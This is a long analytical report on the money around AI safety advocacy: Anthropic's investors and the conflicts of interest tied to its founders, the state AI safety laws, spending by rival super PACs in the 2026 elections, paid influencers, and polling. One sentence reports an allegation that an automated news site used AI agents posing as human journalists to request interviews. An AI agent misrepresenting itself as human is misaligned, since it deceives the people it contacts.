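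Pirate Wires had already given the critics' best answer the day before Johnston published: the country was deciding how to regulate a very powerful technology, partly because of the alarm Coxon had raised, so the public had an interest in knowing who was helping him. That interest doesn't depend on who reposted the story. The critics can also point to Goertzel, who builds AI and has an obvious stake, but who says he began looking into Coxon because his son had found something odd, not because an industry group asked him to.

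Johnston accepted much of this. He agreed that many well-funded groups were trying hard to spread warnings about AI, and he said the accusation fitted the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets". He could test the comparison by running the same searches on posts that praised Coxon and comparing the share that came from staff and grantees of AI safety groups with the share from the original searches.

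## Financial ties between AI safety funders and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, but some of the donors whom critics link to warnings like his invested in the company in its first year. Six days after Coxon resigned, the commentator Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) described "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off", arguing that Anthropic's rising share price funds groups that spread fear of AI, that the fear leads to regulation, and that neither the company nor the groups can afford to stop.

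### The early investors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million that May. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, and attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in 2022, far more than either Tallinn or Moskovitz, but FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 to repay creditors.

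A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that the couple had moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to an excerpt of the article in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass wrote that it was Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, but this is unconfirmed.

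The shares were worth $500 million when the couple gave them away, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company was worth $965 billion when it filed for its stock market listing in 2026, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. If the couple's shares had risen at the same rate, they would have been worth $8 billion, close to Bass's estimate of $7.7 billion. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion, which would make the couple's shares worth $12.5 billion, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares.

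A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that Moskovitz's own fortune was about $10 billion in early 2026, so the donated shares may be worth about as much as everything he has left. Anthropic's success would probably enrich his philanthropy, but not Moskovitz himself. A nonprofit that spent a tenth of $7.7 billion every year could give away $770 million, not far below the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026.

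### Holden Karnofsky and the grant to OpenAI

The personal ties are older than Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced the grant that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married that August.

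The grant brought Open Philanthropy a board seat but no shares. It also helped build the company that became Anthropic's main rival, so it is poor evidence of a long-standing plan to enrich Anthropic. But it shows that friends and future relatives were on both sides of one of Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants.

The conflict became more serious in 2021, when Daniela Amodei became president of Anthropic. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until 2023, so for about two years one of the people in charge of the largest source of AI safety grants was married to the president of an AI company. He acknowledged the conflict publicly and said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. It did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Fortune the next month.

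The family has a large financial stake in Anthropic. At the listing price, the seven founders' shares were worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average. The founders have promised to give away 80%, which would leave them with an average of about $4 billion each.

In autumn 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members can elect most of the company's directors but have no financial stake in it. He could not have profited from Biden's executive order through the trust, but he had a duty to an AI company while his staff were helping with the order. Matheny left the trust that December, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

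### What the stock market listing means for grants

Anthropic's listing could make its employees and founders a larger source of money for AI safety than Moskovitz. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company has 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

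Many of these donors already have ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, could receive some of the employees' money.

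In September 2026 Stan reported that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. The figure comes from Smith's interview with Coefficient's Alexander Berger, who rounded up an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff thought the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion.

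Stan therefore reported the figure correctly, but it covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If a tenth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $4 billion a year, more than twice what its eleven main funders expected to give in 2026.

The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing for the listing, as reported by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The founders could also give the pledged shares away without losing much control. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, a company they own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a founder can keep a say in how it votes by keeping just 2% of his or her shares.

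Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a fund of its own. The company promised in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use those shares for lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover the founders and employees, who can spend their own money on politics.

### The capture argument

The charge of commercial motive depends on three premises: the funders profit if Anthropic does, the rules they support burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and they support those rules because they would profit.

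Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that only some companies would be able to meet the requirements, so a licence "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American, a magazine owned by the right-wing John Birch Society, repeated her argument and added that Open Philanthropy's allies would benefit. The licensing idea did have a connection to Open Philanthropy, because Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, had included such a licence in a list of tentative policy ideas in April 2023.

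Raji's argument applies even if everyone who proposes a licence cares only about safety. Suppose a licence takes a year and $20 million to obtain. An established company can pay out of its revenue and keep selling its older models while it waits. A new company has to spend its investors' money before it has anything to sell, and some investors will decide not to invest.

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic itself, writing on X that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and convinced it that a federal standard was needed. Dario Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important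 customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted small companies. Gizmodo noted that Sacks's own venture capital firm had recently invested in an AI company that sells to federal contractors.

The first premise is partly true. Tallinn had an obvious financial interest when he invested, and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's old shares has one now. But Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was in cryptocurrency, and the OpenAI Foundation does better if OpenAI beats Anthropic. Google also owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, many times what Moskovitz could have held, and few people would conclude that Google therefore wants strict AI rules.

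### Which companies the state laws cover

The best tests of the second premise are California's SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed), its successor SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. All three use a threshold of 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train a model.

| Bill | Developers with the full duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text) | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or spend over $10 million adapting one | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly outside audits | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations |
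| SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | A public safety plan, a report on each new model, notice of serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (as amended) | As in SB 53 | A public safety plan, notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

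None of these laws would burden a small start-up much. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties, and none if it never trains a model above the threshold. SB 1047 had no minimum revenue, so it could have covered a new company that had raised a lot of money but sold nothing. Raji's worry therefore applies more to SB 1047 than to the two later laws, although a company that can spend $100 million training one model can probably afford an audit.

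Complying with SB 53 also costs little for the companies it covers. Suppose it takes ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8% of it on compliance. Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, would spend about 0.01%. This gives Anthropic an advantage over a company just above the threshold, but not over Google, whose parent company has more than ten times Anthropic's revenue.

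Rivals welcomed SB 53 rather than treating it as an attempt to hurt them. Gizmodo noted that an OpenAI executive said the company was "pleased" with it and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. They may have been making the best of a law they could not stop. But Anthropic's criticism of the RAISE Act also doesn't fit a plan to crush small competitors. In June 2025, before New York amended the bill, Clark complained that it could impose huge fines for minor violations and so put smaller companies at risk.

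A better case for the second premise does not depend on start-ups. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei compared AI development to a car that could go 200 miles per hour and said the company might choose to drive at 90. A company that slows down will lose to faster rivals unless a law slows them down too. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, which requires several things the company was already doing. It said that without such a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

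A rule like this would help Anthropic commercially, because Anthropic would have to change less than a more reckless competitor. But a company that cared only about safety would want the same rule for the same reason. We can't infer Anthropic's motive from the content of the law, so the charge depends on the third premise.

### Whether the investments explain the donors' politics

The donors were worried about AI long before they had a stake in Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before he invested. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer. Berger told Smith that people's reaction at the time was "Wait, what? Why would you care about that?"

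Shares bought in 2021 cannot have caused a fear that began in 2012. The fear much more likely led to the investment, because Anthropic's founders promised to take safety more seriously than OpenAI did. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz told the Times.

The dates do not settle the question, however, because someone can be sincerely worried about AI and still come to prefer the remedies that cost their own company least. A donor protecting Anthropic in this way would fund advocacy for disclosure laws but not campaigns to stop AI development.

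Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of exactly this, saying that it does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Sacks and Elmore want opposite things, but a funder that served Anthropic would give both of them reason to complain. Still, a funder might turn down PauseAI US for many innocent reasons, such as thinking that a pause is impossible to achieve or that street protests put officials off. Coefficient also turns down many other groups.

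Open Philanthropy's old grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do little to rebut Elmore. The institute now campaigns for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, but the grants paid for its research and came before that campaign.

The history of SB 1047 is better evidence against the charge. Encode and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. Open Philanthropy had funded the center, and one of Encode's funders distributes Tallinn's money. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill, mainly by removing the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he did not quite endorse it. Groups funded partly by two of Anthropic's investors thus pushed for a stricter law than the company wanted, and the donors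 did not prevent this, though they may not have chosen it.

Tallinn also signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's first public model was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause could have given the company time to catch up. But a longer pause would have delayed the much more powerful model that Anthropic was already planning.

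In November 2026, while Anthropic was selling shares to the public, Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". An investor who cared mainly about the share price would have kept quiet. His remark fits a wider pattern that *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes, in which the company is losing allies that helped create it.

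Grants require more of a donor than public statements do, so they would provide a stronger test. A researcher could list every group that Coefficient and Tallinn have funded since 2021 and count how many had publicly criticised Anthropic and how many had criticised OpenAI. If far fewer had criticised Anthropic, even though the two companies had behaved similarly, this would suggest that the investments affected the donors' choices. The researcher would also need the rejected applications, because the groups that criticised Anthropic most harshly might never have received a grant.

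### Conflicts of interest without bad faith

Suppose a surveyor inspects a house that her sister is selling. She finds a damp patch, which could be harmless condensation or a leak that would cost $30,000 to repair. She honestly thinks it is condensation, but neither she nor the buyer can know whether she would have reached the same conclusion about a stranger's house. The buyer should get another surveyor even if this one is honest.

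Grantmakers' decisions are often uncertain. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals a year that would make life harder for Anthropic and 100 that would not. It funds 20 of the first kind and 30 of the second, because its staff know people at Anthropic and find the company's side a little easier to believe. The staff could defend every rejection, and no one would ever mention Anthropic's share price in an email. But after ten years, the funder would have made 100 fewer grants for work the company disliked than for other work.

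Karnofsky's work at Anthropic raises the same problem. He led the development of the safety policy that the company published in February 2026, and argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. This could easily be the best approach, since companies are more likely to accept such measures. It also best suits an owner of Anthropic shares. This conflict of interest does not make his argument wrong, but it gives people outside the company reason to check it more carefully than they would a disinterested person's.

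The policy also recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to conduct such reviews. Stan describes the result as independent scrutiny "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The money could also distort scrutiny of other companies. If Anthropic's employees gave heavily to Coefficient, OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to bring in Redwood Research again, because Redwood's budget would depend on a competitor's shares.

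Some of the nonprofits have clearer rules than others on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore wrong if he means it literally. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

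Even METR's rule may not cover money that arrives through another funder. Coefficient now invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, which pool donors' money and choose the grants. An Anthropic executive whose direct donation METR would return could give to one of these funds, which could then make a grant to METR. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and so far most of its money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. To keep Anthropic money out once Anthropic's employees can donate their shares, METR would have to ask Coefficient who had contributed to the fund.

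## Money on both sides of the 2026 US elections

American charities may not take sides in elections, so the foundations that pay for most AI safety work can't buy campaign advertisements. Companies, their staff and rich individuals can, through super PACs and advocacy groups, and they did so on both sides of the argument over AI regulation before the elections of 3 November 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

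Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to oppose it and to campaign for stronger safeguards. Their network is centred on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs. Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

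Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers and backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by October, Curi reported. Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two more that support candidates, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Innovation Council Action, the pro-Trump group that Jordan Schachtel advises, does not name its donors. It announced that it would spend at least $100 million, ABC News (2026) reported.

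### Announced, raised and spent

Either side can use the fundraising and spending figures to present itself as the underdog. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, according to its filings (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). On the other side, Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to an analysis shared with Curi.

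The table uses the same measure for both sides, because comparing what one side raised with what the other spent can make either look outmatched by nearly three to one. A supporter of regulation could compare the $140 million the industry raised with the $48 million the safety side spent, while an opponent could compare the $80 million Public First Action raised with the $28.4 million Leading the Future spent.

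| What is counted | For lighter rules | For stronger rules | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything announced, including plans | $350 million (Leading the Future $140 million, Meta $110 million, Innovation Council Action $100 million) | $92 million (Public First Action $80 million, Guardrails Alliance $12 million) | Lighter rules, by 3.8 to 1 |
| Raised, according to the two main networks | $140 million | $80 million | Lighter rules, by 1.8 to 1 |
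| Spent by mid-October | $28.4 million (Leading the Future only) | $48 million | Stronger rules, by 1.7 to 1 |

The last row is the best guide to what voters saw, but it has weaknesses. Axios did not say who wrote the $48 million analysis, which includes gifts from individual researchers as well as spending by groups. Leading the Future's figure leaves out both its donors' personal gifts to candidates and Meta's spending.

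White's tracker gives some support to the conclusion that Leading the Future did not outspend everyone else. Stan, citing WIRED, put Leading the Future's general election spending at about $10 million. Even if all of that came after mid-October, the group's total would be about $38 million, slightly less than half of the $79 million. This makes a large lead for Leading the Future very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the safety side spent more, because some of the remaining money came from groups in neither camp.

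The $140 million is also a poor guide to how much money Leading the Future's super PACs had. By July they had reported raising $75.8 million, according to the tracker White publishes through her newsletter, Citation Needed. An NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) gives a similar figure from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. The other $64 million could have gone to the network's 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to report its income to the Federal Election Commission, or some of it may have been pledged but not yet paid.

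Curi reported that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew, in part because OpenAI's staff revolted. Hashim and Irwin wrote that coverage in their own publication, Transformer, helped cause the revolt. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so if they are right, a philanthropist's grant may have indirectly contributed to the loss of the industry side's largest expected gift. Leading the Future's network reported no new donations in the third quarter.

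Some of the money that did arrive was spent on things other than elections. In July, Leading the Future's super PACs had raised $51 million more than they had spent on candidates, but the network had only about $31 million in its accounts, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Staff, consultants and gifts to other organisations probably account for much of the difference.

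### How an advocacy group hides the first donor

A super PAC that takes money from a 501(c)(4) nonprofit reports that group as its donor, so a journalist can trace the money behind an advertisement only as far as the group.

In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, according to Axios. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so voters who saw the advertisements could not find out who had originally given the money.

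Anthropic apparently did not pay for the Public First Action network's election spending, although reporters often call the network "Anthropic-backed". Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either gift to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. Most people had assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

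Less than half of Public First's money came from Anthropic, contrary to Wang's account that most of it did. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Anthropic's second gift would have brought its share to 40% at most.

The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a donation for one purpose frees other money in the budget for another. Suppose Public First Action wants to spend $40 million on public education and $40 million on elections, and has $40 million from donors other than Anthropic. Without Anthropic's money, it must choose one or do each at half the size. If Anthropic gives $40 million for education, the group can spend all of the other donors' money on elections. Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the group could spend twice as much on elections as it could by splitting the original $40 million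 evenly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC in May, and the committee had to name him in its filings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In the same quarter, the committee gave money to the super PAC backing Bores. Some of Amodei's $1 million may therefore have helped Bores, who had co-written an AI law that applied to Anthropic.

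On the other side, the 501(c)(4) is Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would run advertisements for federal instead of state regulation. An investor who gives $5 million to Leading the Future appears in its filings, but the public would not see the investor's name if the money went to Build American AI, whether the group spent it on its own advertisements or passed it to one of the network's super PACs.

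Leading the Future has also made it harder to see whom it pays. The Intercept analysed its filings and found that it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a finding summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A super PAC has to report its payments, but if it pays a new company that then pays the people who make its advertisements and send its mail, its report lists only the new company. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on political money, complained to the Federal Election Commission about this in May. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

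### Paid influencers and a fake critic

AI safety groups were sponsoring and training video makers, and WIRED reported in May 2026 that Build American AI was also paying influencers on TikTok to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. Fear of China helps the industry argue that strict rules at home would let a rival win. The campaign's donors are unknown because Build American AI doesn't have to name them.

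In June, The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, reported that several accounts on X were connected to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI. It praised China, opposed innovation and posted memes that encouraged violence to stop AI. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which leaves open whether they were a smaller part.

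The Midas Project opposes the industry, so its reports need checking, but the reply makes this one fairly credible. If the report is right, @JonathanDoomer is a clearer case of astroturfing than Humans First, which obscured who had founded it but drew real people to its protests. The account presented an invented member of the other side, apparently created to make that side look dangerous.

In April, Model Republic, the newsletter that published Tyler Johnston's study of the backlash to Jacob Coxon, had alleged a link between Leading the Future and an automated news site, The Wire by Acutus. The site allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. Its articles closely matched the super PAC's policy aims. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a connection, whether between the site and the super PAC or among AI safety groups.

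The evidence is also thin for a campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill to let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Early in 2026, several conservative influencers attacked the bill in similar terms at about the same time. This suggests that somebody gave them talking points, but it doesn't show who did or whether anyone was paid. Chipmakers that wanted to sell to China had an obvious motive. A group paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI seems a less likely sponsor, although people on both sides of the chip debate say their policy is the one that would hurt China.

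### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Nearly all accounts of AI money in these elections start with Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and the winner of that primary was almost certain to take the seat in November. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Fortune (2026) reports that AI safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting him, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First.

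Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him, but he lost on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor. He told the two companies behind the spending that he would not take his cues "from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Both networks got a poor return on their spending. Public First's candidate lost, and Leading the Future didn't gain an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin report that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The defeat helped Leading the Future only if its real aim was to deter other legislators from writing laws like the RAISE Act.

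Leading the Future's spending may have frightened some politicians, but it also brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that the group's early fundraising and campaigning had prompted him to start giving. He feared that politicians would stay silent if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" could go after them. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

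We can't tell from the vote whether Bores lost because of the advertisements against him, because the race was crowded and the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out. Polls taken before and after each burst of advertising would help, especially if pollsters asked voters whether they had seen the advertisements and minded who paid for them.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, and $21.3 million of it (42%) went to Bores's race, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an article in The Intercept. The national total therefore exaggerates how much AI money an ordinary candidate faced.

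### The general election

After New York, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mainly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. It even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The network says AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

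Backing safe candidates makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A super PAC that backs five candidates in close races, three of whom lose, has a success rate of 40%. If it also spends a little on 45 incumbents in safe seats, its rate rises to 94%, though the extra spending changed no results.

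Close races are therefore better evidence of what the money achieved. The table gives results from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table leaves out money from cryptocurrency groups, which was much larger in some places.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
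| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
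| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Pete Ricketts |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |

South Carolina was the largest of these losses. Stan gives a higher figure, $4.8 million, for the same candidate, Graham, whom Andrews had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that an opponent could now use an AI network's support against a candidate, though Graham might have lost anyway.

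Both networks lost in most of these places when they backed Republicans, while Public First did better in Colorado, where its money helped a Democrat. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). In this table, a candidate's party predicts the result better than the source or amount of the AI money. A safety group that seeks allies in both parties will lose some races whenever one party does badly, so Public First's defeat in Alabama is weak evidence that voters rejected its message.

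The Alliance for a Better Future's choices make more sense as support for Republicans than as support for either AI network. It defended state AI laws, which put it close to the safety side, but in Kansas it paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. In Michigan it opposed El-Sayed, who had called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

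Safety groups kept adding money in the last weeks of the campaign. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing the US House campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. A newer safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance has also opposed some Democrats, including Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. The fundraising committee of the Hispanic members of Congress defended him, and some Democrats warned that the group's strategy could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

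In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results mostly support his claim, but super PACs also try to influence people already in office, and a donor may count a grateful incumbent in a safe seat as a success. Votes on AI bills in the new Congress would be a better test of that influence than the election results.

### How much of this money is philanthropic

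Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. It places Anthropic on the industry's side, listing it as a donor alongside OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The study argues that a very small group is using its wealth to drown out ordinary voters.

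This is a reasonable way to classify Anthropic, which has an interest in the rules it will have to follow even when it asks for stricter ones. But the study describes the money as "an open effort to elect candidates", which doesn't fit the $40 million that Anthropic says can't be used for elections. If the study counts both of Anthropic's gifts, they make up about 22% of its total. The total also combines money from donors who want opposing laws, so it measures the industry's political spending rather than support for any one policy.

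None of the $48 million that the safety side spent on races legally counts as charity. Donors cannot deduct their contributions from their taxes, and charities may not contribute. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups but does not say it paid for any of the election spending. The $48 million is less than 5% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026.

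Some of this money looks like philanthropy if it is judged by motive. Eliosoff has no obvious financial interest in the rules he wants, and he has given to both parties. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC concerned mainly with regulating AI, which spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the Colorado primary. But motive is a generous test, because Brockman's spending would pass it too by his own account. He has said that it serves OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

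Much of the safety side's money came from people who work in AI. The researchers Curi names include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Cerón Uribe gave to the side opposing the super PAC that OpenAI's president had funded, and stricter regulation might well reduce the value of any OpenAI shares he owns. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient's grants, so some of Bhatt's salary probably came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but he could spend his pay as he liked. Anthropic's employees can also each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, the company's political committee, which donates to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

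Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June, and the largest unknown is who those donors were. If much of the money came from Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn, the people who pay for much of the field's research also paid for much of its campaigning. The money could instead have come from hundreds of engineers at AI companies, who would then have been funding a campaign to regulate their own employers. Public First Action could settle the question by publishing a list of its donors, but the law does not require it to.

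## Did the money cause the public concern?

The super PACs of 2026 were competing for voters who were already more doubtful than hopeful about AI. David Sacks had blamed donors for those doubts a year earlier. If he was right, concern about the dangers the donors warned of should have risen after they spent their money, among the people their spending reached.

### What repeated polls found

Poll answers shift with the wording, so the most useful polls have asked the same question for years. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked in six surveys since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes Americans feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. (The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them.) Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey series with Bentley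 University, reports how many people think AI does more harm than good, and respondents could also answer that the harm and good are equal. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives without offering that middle answer.

Neither AI companies nor AI safety groups run these three polls. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) includes all three among five surveys that drew their samples at random, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a fourth series, needs more caution because it comes from a progressive polling project that also advises politicians on their messages.

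| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026, 3,488 adults) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026, 3,270 adults) |
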